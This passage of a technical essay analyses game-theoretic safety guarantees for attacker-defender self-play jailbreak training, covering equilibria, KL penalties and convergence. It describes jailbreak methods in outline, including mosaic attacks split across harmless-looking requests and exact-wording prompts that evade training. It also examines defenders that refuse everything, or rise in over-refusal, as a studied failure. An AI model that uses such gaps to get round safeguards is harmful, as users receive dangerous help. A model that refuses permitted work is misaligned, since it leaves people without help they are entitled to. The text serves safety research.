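The attacker must also be able to send any prompt. If it can write only prompts from a limited set, the proof shows safety only for that set. The theorem therefore doesn't cover jailbreaks that the language model used as the attacker could never produce. The proof also assumes that each player can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed. When both players share one model, this holds only if training can change the model's behavior under one role's instructions without changing its behavior under the other's.

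In the theorem, "safe" means that the judge rates the answer as safe. A harmful answer that the judge misclassifies therefore counts as safe, and a defender could fully meet the theorem's guarantee while giving such answers to every user who asked for them.

The theorem describes an exact equilibrium, which training can at best approach, but the guarantee weakens gradually with distance from that equilibrium. If neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies, the same steps show that every prompt scores at least $-2\varepsilon$ on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is −0.1, so on a harmful prompt where nothing scores higher than a refusal, the defender could give an unsafe answer up to 10% of the time. The value of $\varepsilon$ has to account for the best attack that exists, which is much harder to measure than the best attack found so far.

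### When only the average is safe

Liu and colleagues write the defender's response as $\pi_D^*(y_A)$, as though each prompt had one fixed answer. Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can get a safe reply one time and an unsafe one the next. The proof still works if we treat the score as an average over these replies, but the guarantee then applies to the average score and not to each reply.

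Suppose the defender answers a question about drug doses unsafely 20% of the time, scoring −1, and helpfully 80% of the time, scoring +0.5. Its average score is −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2, which satisfies the theorem.

This defender can be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only plainly harmful requests, for which no response scores above 0, and the defender refuses them all, the score is 0. Switching to the question about doses would raise the defender's average to +0.2, so the attacker has no reason to do it. The defender has no reason to improve its answer to that question, because the attacker never asks it. Outside the game, a user who asks it once has a 20% chance of getting an unsafe answer, and a user who asks it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one.

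How often the defender can fail depends on how well the judge rewards helpful answers. If a helpful answer scores $h$ and the defender answers unsafely with probability $p$, the average is $(1-p)h - p$. This stays at or above zero as long as

$$p \le \frac{h}{1+h}.$$

For $h = 0.5$ the limit is one answer in three, and for the maximum of $h = 1$ it is one in two.

This problem does not arise for two kinds of prompt. The first is any prompt for which no response scores higher than a refusal. Good answers to such a prompt cannot offset bad ones, so an average score of zero rules out unsafe answers. The second is any prompt the attacker sends at equilibrium, because a defender that sometimes answered it unsafely could raise its score by refusing in those cases. The gap is therefore limited to prompts that have useful answers and that the attacker does not send, which could include many ordinary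 questions on sensitive subjects.

### Requiring the best reply to every prompt

Wen and colleagues close this gap by asking for more than a Nash equilibrium. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender must give the best possible reply to every prompt, including those that the attacker never sends:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot \mid y_A) \in \arg\max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)}\big[r_D(y_A, y_D)\big] \quad \text{for every } y_A.$$

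Here $r_D$ is the defender's reward. The attacker must choose its prompts as well as it can, given the defender's replies. If every prompt has some safe fallback, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least zero, the theorem guarantees that every answer the defender might give also has a reward of at least zero. Wen and colleagues define such answers as safe.

The claim is correct. A strategy that maximises average reward gives only answers with the highest reward, since moving probability from a worse answer to a better one would raise the average. The highest reward is at least that of the fallback, which is at least zero. In the example about drug doses, the defender would raise its average from +0.2 to +0.5 by always giving the helpful answer, so a defender that fails 20% of the time is not at equilibrium.

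Wen and colleagues say that the earlier theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. This is true, but the expectation is over the defender's sampled answers. Theorem 1 covers each prompt separately, so the guarantee is not an average over prompts.

The proof for MAGIC doesn't involve the attacker. It holds even if the attacker plays badly or the game isn't zero-sum, because the first condition of the equilibrium already requires the defender to give the answer the judge scores highest for every prompt. The theorem therefore nearly restates the definition of the equilibrium, and the hard part is training a defender that meets it. During training, MAGIC's defender sees only prompts written by the current attacker, so nothing in the game directly corrects its replies to other prompts.

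If the attacker sent every prompt at least occasionally, the two kinds of equilibrium would be the same, because every prompt would be tested. A language model gives every string some probability, but a prompt with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never appear in training, so the defender will learn nothing from it.

### Equilibria with useless defenders

Developers want a defender to be helpful as well as safe. La Malfa and colleagues show that in the game of Theorem 1, a defender that refuses everything can be in equilibrium. An ideal defender, which refuses only when it has to and otherwise gives the most helpful safe answer, can also be in equilibrium.

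A prompt is malicious here if no response to it scores above 0. Against an attacker that sends only malicious prompts, a defender that always refuses scores 0, and no other defense can score higher. The attacker cannot push the score below 0 by sending different prompts, because the defender refuses all of them. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

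The ideal defender is in equilibrium with the same attacker. It scores 0 on malicious prompts and more than 0 on all others, so the attacker has no incentive to stop sending malicious ones. The attacker avoids harmless prompts in this game because a good answer to one would raise the defender's score.

La Malfa and colleagues restrict the always-refuse argument to attackers that stay close to a reference attacker, because they argue that real attacks keep roughly the same meaning as they adapt. The basic result doesn't need this restriction. The defender's expected payoff is 0 in both equilibria, since all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, although La Malfa and colleagues describe the two as having the lowest and highest expected payoff for the defender. The two defenders differ only in how they treat harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends.

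For the same reason, the score does not show which of the two defenders training has reached, since both receive the same prompts and refuse them all. Many other defenders lie between them, including one that answers half of all harmless questions and the one that sometimes gives unsafe advice about drug doses. As long as malicious prompts exist, any defender whose average score is at least zero on every prompt forms an equilibrium with an attacker that sends only malicious ones. Every defender that meets Theorem 1's conclusion is therefore in some equilibrium, so the theorem cannot be made any stronger for this game.

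Subgame perfection requires the defender to give its best reply to every prompt, even one the attacker never sends. This rules out a defender that always refuses, if the judge scores useful answers to harmless prompts above 0. Always refusing also stops being an equilibrium strategy if every prompt, however harmful, has a safe response that scores above a refusal, because the defender would gain by switching to that response whatever the attacker sent. TriPlay-RL's defender reward works this way, giving +1 for safe and useful guidance and 0 for a plain refusal.

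### Attacks spread over several requests

Theorem 1 covers one prompt and one response. An attacker can instead divide a harmful goal into several requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mosaic attack. If the judge looks at each exchange separately, the defender can score zero or more every time and still supply everything the attacker needs.

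This game lasts a fixed number of turns, and the judge evaluates the whole conversation. In conversations with a malicious goal, the defender's payoff is −1 if its answers, taken together, are harmful and 0 otherwise. A defender that refuses every request therefore gets 0, the highest possible payoff, against every attacker. It is in equilibrium with any attacker, not only with one that avoids harmless prompts.

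In this game, equilibrium fully guarantees safety. No conversation scores above 0, so good conversations cannot make up for bad ones, and a defender that even occasionally failed against some attack would do worse than one that always refused. But equilibrium guarantees nothing about usefulness. Liu and Jaques, who co-wrote Self-RedTeam, also co-wrote this paper, so the critics and the people behind Theorem 1 now agree on this point.

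The result applies most directly to training that uses only harmful goals. Safety Self-Play comes close to this case, because all its seeds are harmful and a refusal earns the defender the maximum reward. La Malfa and colleagues recommend a different objective for the sequential game, which is to find, among the defenders that never fail, the one that is most helpful to harmless users in the worst case.

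That objective is hard to meet for a defender without memory. The same request may come from a harmless user who needs the answer and from a malicious user for whom the answer is the last missing piece. A defender that sees only this request must answer both users with the same probability $a$. It then fails against the malicious user with probability $a$, and it helps the harmless one only when it answers. To never fail, it must set $a = 0$ and help nobody who asks this question. Showing it the last few requests doesn't solve the problem in general, because the request that distinguishes the two users may have come earlier.

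La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender can avoid every failure and still be helpful if it keeps a suitable running record of the conversation, which they call a watchman. The record must separate points where an answer could lead to harm from points where it could not. Harmless users must also need answers only at safe points, one reply must suit all harmless users whose records look the same, and refusing throughout must never complete an attack.

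The record may need to distinguish every combination of fragments seen so far. With 20 relevant fragments there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations, though 20 yes-or-no entries are enough to store any one of them. Errors also add up over a conversation. If the watchman wrongly marks an unsafe point as safe at most 1% of the time, the chance of failure over ten turns is at most 10%.

The experiments in the same paper show that training can also make models safer but less useful. La Malfa and colleagues trained separate attacker and defender adapters on frozen models, with 815 malicious and 900 harmless seeds. On goals taken from WildJailbreak, the attack success rate (ASR) against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For Gemma4-26B-A4B, the ASR fell by about 6 percentage points, from 42.1% to 36.2%, but refusals rose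 by more than 10 points, from 0.1% to 10.6%, even though the defender's training included harmless requests.

### Self-RedTeam's own payoffs

Self-RedTeam trains with different payoffs from those in Theorem 1. In training, a refusal earns $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$ if the prompt is harmful but $r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$ if it is harmless. This difference removes the always-refuse equilibrium.

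If both sizes are 1 and the defender refuses everything, it earns 2 on each harmful prompt and 0 on each harmless one, so the attacker does best by sending only harmless prompts. The defender can then earn 2 instead of 0 by answering them, so the pair is not in equilibrium. For other sizes, the defender gains $2r_{\text{refusal}}$ per prompt by answering, so the argument holds whenever the refusal term is above zero. In practice the attacker doesn't have to change its behaviour, because half of the seeds are already harmless. La Malfa and colleagues' objection is right about the game in the theorem, but it doesn't apply to the payoffs used to train the models.

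The same payoffs cause trouble for the theorem itself. If WildGuard labels a prompt harmless and the response harmful, the defender earns

$$-r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}.$$

A defender that gives a harmful answer to a prompt judged harmless loses the harm term but gains the refusal term, because not refusing counts as correct. This can happen when the defender adds dangerous information when answering an innocent question, or when a disguise hides the harm in the prompt but not in the answer. If the two terms are equal in size, the total is 0, the same as for refusing. If $r_{\text{harm}} = 1$ and $r_{\text{refusal}} = 2$, the harmful answer earns +1 and the refusal −1, so the reward favors the harmful answer.

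A reward of zero or more therefore doesn't always mean that the answer was safe. The two premises are that refusals never score below zero and that unsafe answers always do. Both hold only if the harm term is larger than the refusal term. Liu and colleagues write the sizes of these terms as symbols, and their method doesn't require the harm term to be larger.

Even with a larger harm term, an average above zero means less here than in the original game, because refusing a harmful prompt now earns a positive reward that can offset harmful answers to the same prompt. With both sizes at 1, a defender that refuses a harmful request 60% of the time and complies 40% averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4.

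A much stronger result comes from replacing the always-refusing fallback with a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and gives a harmless answer to every harmless one. This defender earns $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$ on every prompt, the highest reward in the game, so the equilibrium defender must average at least as much. If the equilibrium defender averaged less on some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the overall average down. The equilibrium defender must therefore average the maximum on every prompt, and since no answer can earn more than the maximum, every answer it might give must earn the maximum.

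With Self-RedTeam's game payoffs, then, every Nash equilibrium has an ideal defender by the judge's definition. The defender never gives a harmful answer, refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one. This holds for any positive sizes of the two terms and does not require subgame perfection. Besides limiting over-refusal, the refusal term gives the attacker a reason to test the defender on harmless prompts too, so the defender's weaknesses can no longer go untested on prompts that the attacker avoids.

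The stronger result also requires a more capable model. Any model can refuse everything, but the new fallback requires it to recognise which prompts the judge will call harmful. Suppose a defender cannot tell a certain harmful prompt from a certain harmless one, and must either refuse or answer as asked. With both sizes at 1, refusing earns +2 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the harmless one, while answering earns −2 and +2 respectively. If the defender refuses with probability $q$, it averages $4q - 2$ on the harmful prompt and $2 - 2q$ on the harmless one. Both averages equal +2/3 when $q = 2/3$. At this equilibrium the defender complies with the harmful request one time in three, although its average reward is positive on both prompts.

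A defender that can write a careful partial answer does better. If the answer is harmless for both prompts, the defender earns 0 on the harmful prompt and +2 on the harmless one. It then refuses half the time, gives the partial answer half the time, averages +1 on each prompt, and never complies with the harmful request. So the safety of the equilibrium depends on what the model can recognise and write as well as on the rules of the game.

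### Extra rewards as constraints

Self-RedTeam's full rewards also include the format terms and the attacker's faithfulness term, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In the ICML version of the paper, Liu and colleagues address this by treating the extra terms as constraints. The attacker may use only strategies in a set $\mathcal{C}_A$, which follow the format and can still produce harmless prompts. The defender may use only strategies in a set $\mathcal{C}_D$, which follow the format and don't refuse harmless prompts. Within these sets, the players compete over the harm and refusal terms alone, so the game is zero-sum again. Nobody can strictly enforce these constraints on a neural network, so the algorithm penalises violations with a weight $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the penalised game approaches the constrained one. For a large enough finite $\lambda$, Liu and colleagues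 cite a standard result that bounds the difference between the two games' solutions.

They add that Theorem 1 applies to the constrained game "verbatim", but the proof has to change. It relies on a defender that refuses everything, and $\mathcal{C}_D$ forbids refusing harmless prompts. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts can replace it, but this defender must again be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The guarantee also covers only prompts that a permitted attacker could send. If faithfulness only requires the prompt and the seed to have the same label, that still includes every prompt, because there are both harmful and harmless seeds. If the attacker must also stay on the seed's topic, as its instructions require, the guarantee doesn't cover prompts on other topics.

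We can handle the format and faithfulness terms with a direct argument, without constraints or a large $\lambda$. If we again assume that the defender can recognise harmful prompts, then at equilibrium it gives the ideal response to every prompt the attacker sends, so the attacker gets the lowest possible game payoff. If some other prompt got a worse response, the attacker could send it from a seed with the same label, keep its format and faithfulness bonuses, and earn more. So the defender must respond ideally to every prompt, whatever the sizes of the extra terms, even though the rewards are not zero-sum.

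The KL penalty is a more serious departure from the theorem. The proof lets the attacker switch to any prompt without penalty, whereas training penalizes the attacker for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a jailbreak works only in one exact wording of 150 tokens, and the starting model gives it a perplexity of 25, about the level that Liu and colleagues report for self-play attacks. If the attacker sent it every time, the KL penalty would be 0.01 × 150 × ln 25, or about 4.8. With both game terms at 1, turning a refusal into a success gains only 4. The attacker would not use this jailbreak even if it worked every time, so the defender would never learn to resist it. The penalty is smaller for attacks that work in many wordings, because the attacker can spread its probability over them. The defender's weak spots are therefore long, unusual prompts that depend on exact wording, which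 a user outside the game can send without penalty.

Liu and colleagues cite two results as evidence that the penalties are strong enough: the defender's responses become almost 100% harmless during training, and its benchmark results improve. The harmlessness rate measures the defender's success against only the attacker in the same run, while the theorem requires success against every attacker. Many of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts still worked on the trained defenders.

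## Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Theorem 1 describes players that are already at a Nash equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that it does not guarantee training will reach one. Other results in game theory cover how players learn to reach an equilibrium, and they allow one policy to play both roles. But they assume that players can adopt any strategy, and many of them concern the average of a player's strategies over time. Self-play trains a neural network, which cannot adopt every strategy, and developers use its final version, not an average of earlier versions.

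### One policy for both roles

The attacker and defender have different moves, but a single policy can play both sides without changing the game. In 1950, Gale, Kuhn and Tucker studied how to turn zero-sum matrix games into symmetric ones, in which both players have the same options. In the version that fits self-play, a coin toss assigns the roles, so a strategy must cover both. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) gives the example of chess, where a good player must know how to play both White and Black.

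Let $\sigma = (\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be such a strategy, and let $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ again be the defender's average score. Against an opponent that plays $\sigma' = (\pi_A', \pi_D')$, the expected payoff is

$$U(\sigma, \sigma') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\pi_A', \pi_D) - V(\pi_A, \pi_D')\big].$$

Swapping the players reverses the sign, so every strategy scores 0 against itself. Suppose $\sigma$ never loses on average against any opponent. Then $V(\pi_A', \pi_D) \ge V(\pi_A, \pi_D')$ for every $\pi_A'$ and $\pi_D'$. Setting $\pi_A' = \pi_A$ shows that the defender cannot gain by changing only its own strategy, and setting $\pi_D' = \pi_D$ shows the same for the attacker. The two halves of $\sigma$ therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The converse also holds. In the two-by-two jailbreak game, the equilibrium strategy loses 1/3 on average as defender and wins 1/3 as attacker, so it breaks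 even.

*On Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Griesmer, Hoffman and Robinson, 1963) extended the idea to games that are not zero-sum. The attacker and defender can therefore still share a policy when the attacker earns a faithfulness bonus or has a different goal, as in AdvGame.

A language model is a strategy of this kind if it is told its role and can combine any way of attacking with any way of defending. If a single weight determined both the share of harmful requests and the refusal rate, and kept them equal, the model could never play the equilibrium of the two-by-two game, which needs a harmful share of 1/3 and a refusal rate of 2/3. A large network has far more freedom to set the two separately, but the mathematics does not establish whether it will learn to do so in training.

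### Existence, averages and speed

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. In symbols,

$$\max_{\pi_D} \min_{\pi_A} V(\pi_A, \pi_D) = \min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} V(\pi_A, \pi_D).$$

The jailbreak game is finite because Self-RedTeam limits each output to 2,048 tokens, although a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens still allows $10^{10{,}240}$ outputs of that length. The other condition, that players can use any mixture of strategies, is harder to meet. Even the two-by-two game has no equilibrium if players can't randomise. A given network may not be able to express every mixture, and averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. The theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium among all possible strategies, but not among the settings of a particular network's weights.

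Fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, is one of the oldest ways to look for an equilibrium. In each round, both players choose the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far. Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach equilibrium in zero-sum games. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that they can do so very slowly. The duality gap, which measures the remaining distance, is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best reply. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, the paper constructs a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the gap after $t$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/k}$. With $k = 4$ there are only 20 actions, but reducing the gap to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. These games are special constructions, and nothing suggests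 that the jailbreak game shares their structure, but they show that a method proven to converge may still be far from equilibrium after a few hundred steps.

No-regret learning gives a similar guarantee for a wider class of methods. A player's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by using the best single strategy in hindsight throughout. If the attacker's and defender's total regrets after $T$ rounds are $G_A$ and $G_D$, then

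$$\text{duality gap of the average strategies} = \frac{G_A + G_D}{T}.$$

A no-regret method makes total regret grow more slowly than $T$, so the gap shrinks towards zero. This is again a result about averages.

It also depends on the game being zero-sum. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* describes a game with three options per player and only partly opposed interests. Under fictitious play, even the players' average strategies cycle around the only equilibrium without approaching it. The zero-sum condition matters here because AdvGame is deliberately not zero-sum, and neither are Self-RedTeam's full rewards.

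### Circling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. As a jailbreak game, suppose the attacker chooses tactic A or B and the defender can prepare for only one of them. The defender scores +1 if it prepared for the right tactic and −1 if it did not. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker uses A and $q$ the probability that the defender prepares for A. The defender's average score is

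$$V = (2p - 1)(2q - 1),$$

and the only equilibrium is $p = q = 1/2$. The gradient of $V$ is $4(p - \tfrac12)$ with respect to $q$ and $4(q - \tfrac12)$ with respect to $p$. With a step size of 1/4, the defender therefore raises $q$ by $p - \tfrac12$, and the attacker lowers $p$ by $q - \tfrac12$. The table starts close to equilibrium and gives both probabilities in per cent.

| Update | Attacker uses A | Defender prepares for A |
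|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 50 | 54 |
| 3 | 46 | 54 |
| 4 | 42 | 50 |
| 5 | 42 | 42 |
| 6 | 50 | 34 |
| 7 | 66 | 34 |
| 8 | 82 | 50 |

The defender moves toward the attacker's preference, and the attacker moves away from the defender's. After eight updates, their strategies have circled the equilibrium once and are 16 times as far from it as at the start. But over the first eight rows, the attacker's average is 50% and the defender's is 46.25%, so the averages are much closer to equilibrium than the latest strategies.

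Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With steps a tenth as large, a full circle takes about 63 updates and increases the distance from the equilibrium by 37%. Even with infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that a broad family of learning methods behaves this way in zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

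Unlike a player in matching pennies, a real defender has the advantage of reading the attacker's prompt before replying. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges in zero-sum games of perfect information, where nothing relevant is hidden, but in other games it can oscillate and leave policies that are easy to exploit. The game in Theorem 1 has perfect information because the score depends only on the prompt and the response. The same is true of Self-RedTeam's harm and refusal terms, because WildGuard labels the rewritten prompt that the defender reads. MAGIC and AdvGame lack perfect information because the defender's reward depends on a seed prompt that the defender never sees.

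Perfect information helps only if the defender can use it. A network that cannot distinguish two prompts has to treat them alike, so it is again guessing which one it has received. Training on one tactic can also weaken the defence against another. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains that self-play produces steadily stronger players when the game is roughly transitive, meaning that a player who beats a strong opponent also tends to beat weaker ones. In games like rock-paper-scissors, self-play can instead cycle through the same strategies. Jailbreak training is closer to the transitive case if defenders still resist old attacks after training on new ones, but it can cycle if they lose that resistance.

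### Why the final model is a latest strategy

Developers normally deploy one set of weights, which is the player's latest strategy, and the theorems about averages do not apply to it. To use the average strategy, a developer would have to save the model throughout training and pick a saved version at random for each conversation. For a 14-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, 200 versions would take up 5.6 terabytes. Random selection would also help persistent attackers, who could start new conversations until they met a version with the right weakness.

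AdvGame comes closer to averaging, since it keeps a moving average of each player's weights and uses it as the final model. The theorems don't apply to this average either, because it mainly reflects recent steps and averages weights instead of behaviour. It could still dampen circling, which might be one reason why removing it raised the attack success rate (ASR) so sharply. But the average also smooths out ordinary noise, which could explain the rise too.

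Another approach, taken in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games* (2022), is to change the learning rule so that the latest strategy itself converges. In matching pennies, this happens if each player responds to where the other is about to move. With the smaller steps, each circle then reduces the distance from equilibrium by about 27%. AdvGame uses this idea by judging each attack against the better of the defender's two replies, as a stand-in for a slightly improved defender.

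### A penalty that leaves one equilibrium

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both penalise each player for drifting from a reference model. Paulus and colleagues argue that this gives AdvGame a unique equilibrium if the players can set the probability of every output freely. For a given prompt $x$, the defender's best policy is then

$$\pi_D^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R_D(x, y)/\beta}.$$

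The exponential raises or lowers each response's probability relative to the reference model, according to the reward. Only one policy satisfies this formula, and it does not depend on how often the attacker sends $x$. Once the defender's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem has the same form and also has one solution.

Because the solution determines how the defender replies to every prompt, it avoids the problem in Theorem 1's game, where a defender that refuses everything and a helpful one can both be in equilibrium. But the equilibrium defender is not fully safe. Suppose a refusal scores 0 and an unsafe answer −1, and $\beta$ is 0.1 as in AdvGame. The exponential then multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045. If the reference model answers a jailbreak unsafely 99% of the time and otherwise refuses, the equilibrium defender answers unsafely 0.4% of the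 time. If the reference model refuses only once in a million attempts, the equilibrium defender still answers unsafely 98% of the time. Theorem 1 rules out this result on a plainly harmful prompt, because its game has no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

A smaller $\beta$ brings the defender closer to the one in the theorem. With Self-RedTeam's $\beta$ of 0.01 and a reward difference of 4 between refusing and complying, the factor is $e^{-400}$, which in principle removes almost any unsafe behavior. A smaller $\beta$ also weakens the pull that steadies training.

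The uniqueness argument does not establish uniqueness for the game used in AdvGame training. In the derivation, the defender can use the seed prompt and its label, which marks the request as harmful or benign. The trained defender receives only the attacker's prompt and, as Paulus and colleagues note, has to infer the rest. Its best reply to an ambiguous prompt therefore depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for harmful seeds, so the defender's problem can no longer be solved independently of the attacker's.

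Networks also cannot set every probability freely, since a change for one prompt affects others. Even if the equilibrium is unique, training may not find it. In matching pennies with the smaller steps, if each update also moves both players 2% of the way back towards 50%, they spiral inward and their distance from equilibrium halves about every 46 updates. With the larger steps in the table, no pull towards 50% is strong enough to make them converge. In practice, AdvGame's stability also depended on the training method. Both versions use a KL penalty, but the DPO version trained stably, while under GRPO the defender's reward on validation prompts fluctuated and then declined.

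### What the training runs show

Self-RedTeam's training curves show no obvious cycles, but Liu and colleagues average them over three runs, which could hide cycles that occur at different times. A win rate against the current attacker also can't show whether the players are at equilibrium. At update 6 in the matching-pennies table, the attacker wins 50% of the time, as it would at equilibrium. But the defender prepares for tactic A only 34% of the time, so an attacker that always used A would win 66% of the time.

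We can learn little about convergence from the length of the run. Liu and colleagues planned a learning-rate schedule of 300 steps and stopped at 200, when the rate was still about a third of its initial value. If each step uses one batch of 128 prompts, the run covers 25,600 prompts, or about one pass through the seeds. The attacker rewrites only half of them. The falling learning rate also flattens the curves, whether or not the players are near equilibrium.

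*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains attacker and defender adapters in alternating blocks of 10 steps for up to 500 steps, and selects the defender from the point where the attacker's reward levels off. The paper warns that further training risks fitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. This is sensible, but the attacker's reward can level off while the attacker is still missing many possible attacks. GPT-Red's training curves, which Wallace and colleagues describe as healthy, likewise track success against a defender from the same run.

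### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Exploitability measures how much a player's opponent could gain by switching to a best reply. For a trained attacker and defender, the two possible gains are

$$g_A = V(\pi_A, \pi_D) - \min_{\pi_A'} V(\pi_A', \pi_D), \qquad g_D = \max_{\pi_D'} V(\pi_A, \pi_D') - V(\pi_A, \pi_D).$$

The sum $g_A + g_D$ is the duality gap, which is zero only at equilibrium. In Theorem 1's game, this gap also replaces the $2\varepsilon$ in the bound for approximate equilibria, so no prompt's average score can fall below $-(g_A + g_D)$.

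Researchers can't search every possible attacker, but they can estimate $g_A$ by freezing the finished defender and training a new attacker against it. If the new attacker does much better than the old one, the players were not at equilibrium. If it does no better, that is weaker evidence that they were, because a stronger attacker might still exist. Repeating the test with several starting models and more compute would make it more convincing. Liu and colleagues already train an attacker against a fixed defender as a baseline, and could use the same procedure on the finished defender.

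The paper does not use exploitability to argue that training approaches the safe equilibrium, and its benchmark results suggest a sizeable gap. WildJailbreak's stored prompts still succeeded between 21% and 54% of the time on the five trained models, while the trained attacker almost never succeeds by the end of the run. If an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores 0, an attacker that picked stored prompts at random would gain at least about 0.2 over the trained attacker.

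The theorem's attacker could do even better by repeating a single prompt that works. Liu and colleagues ran their safety tests at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most likely next token, so a prompt that succeeds once should succeed every time. Repeating it would therefore push $g_A$ close to its maximum. A more informative test would require the new attacker to work from many seeds, stay faithful to them and face the same KL penalty as the original.

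Paulus and colleagues provide part of such a test. With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's own attacker broke its Qwen defender on 11.3% of HarmBench requests. PAIR and TAP, which also write readable prompts, succeeded less often, on 7.2% and 10.0%. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find strings that are often unreadable, succeeded on 25.3%. The trained attacker is therefore far from the best possible one, although AdvGame's KL penalty is meant to discourage strings like GCG's. On Llama, TAP did somewhat better than the trained attacker (12.8% against 9.7%). PAIR and TAP search for prompts without updating the attacking model's weights, so an attacker newly trained against the frozen defender might find more weaknesses than they did.

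## Whether shared weights make the roles interfere

When the attacker and defender share a policy, an update for one role may also change how the model plays the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that self-play then collapses into self-consistency, in which attacks no longer put pressure on the defender. Their derivation points to a milder kind of interference but doesn't establish a collapse. Several experiments have found signs of this milder interference.

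### The argument for collapse

The argument uses the simplified game from Theorem 1, in which the defender scores $r$ and the attacker scores $-r$. La Malfa and colleagues write both roles as one policy $\pi_\theta$ and add the two players' updates:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_A, y_D)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big].$$

The defender's gradient improves the defence by making high-scoring responses more likely, and the attacker's gradient improves the attacks by making prompts that lead to low scores more likely.

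If the defender resists an attack and $r$ is positive, the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle instead of looking for stronger ones. If the attack succeeds, $r$ is negative, so the update makes the attack more likely and the unsafe response less likely. Both changes act on the same weights at once, so La Malfa and colleagues expect the gradients to conflict and leave the model in a "stagnant middle ground", where it neither attacks nor defends well.

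They also work out how a step for the defender alone affects the attacker. If $J_A$ and $J_D$ are the players' average rewards and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then to first order

$$J_A(\theta^+) \approx J_A(\theta) + \eta\,\langle \nabla J_A, \nabla J_D \rangle.$$

The inner product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other.

### What the derivation leaves standing

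The weights $\theta$ determine both the prompt and the response, and the game is zero-sum, so $J_A = -J_D$ whatever the weights are. If we differentiate both objectives in full, the two gradients cancel exactly and the model never changes. The combined update above isn't zero because it takes only the part of each gradient that comes from the role's own text:

$$g_D = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A)\big], \qquad g_A = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big].$$

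Self-RedTeam trains with partial gradients of this kind, so the combined update describes the right procedure. The first-order formula needs a correction, however. The full gradient of the defender's reward is $g_D - g_A$, so a defender step changes the attacker's reward by

$$\eta\big(\langle g_A, g_D \rangle - \lVert g_D \rVert^2\big).$$

Any attacker incurs the loss $\lVert g_D \rVert^2$ when its opponent improves, even if the two have separate weights. Sharing weights adds only the inner product, and when that is negative, the defender's step also makes the model worse at writing attacks.

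Suppose both roles update at once, and we test each against a frozen copy of its old opponent. The attacker's reward rises by $\eta(\lVert g_A \rVert^2 + \langle g_A, g_D \rangle)$ and the defender's by $\eta(\lVert g_D \rVert^2 + \langle g_A, g_D \rangle)$. A negative inner product reduces both gains by the same amount. If the two updated roles play each other instead, these reductions cancel, and the defender's score changes by $\eta(\lVert g_D \rVert^2 - \lVert g_A \rVert^2)$, as it would with separate weights. Researchers therefore can't detect interference from win rates recorded during self-play and have to test each role against a fixed opponent.

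The claim about failed attacks is weaker, because every attacker trained by reinforcement learning, including La Malfa and colleagues' own adapter attacker, lowers the probability of attacks that fail. The moving-target argument depends on this. Separate weights don't guarantee varied attacks either. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which trains separate adapters, reports that training attacker and defender together with GRPO tends to make the attacks less diverse.

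La Malfa and colleagues also leave out the seed prompt and the role instructions "without loss of generality", but these inputs affect how much the two gradients overlap. If a model stored a separate, adjustable probability for every output under every input, the attacker's and defender's updates would change different numbers because their instructions differ, and the inner product of the gradients would be zero. A neural network uses most of the same weights whatever its instructions are, so some overlap is likely. The algebra doesn't determine its size or sign.

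### A toy model of interference

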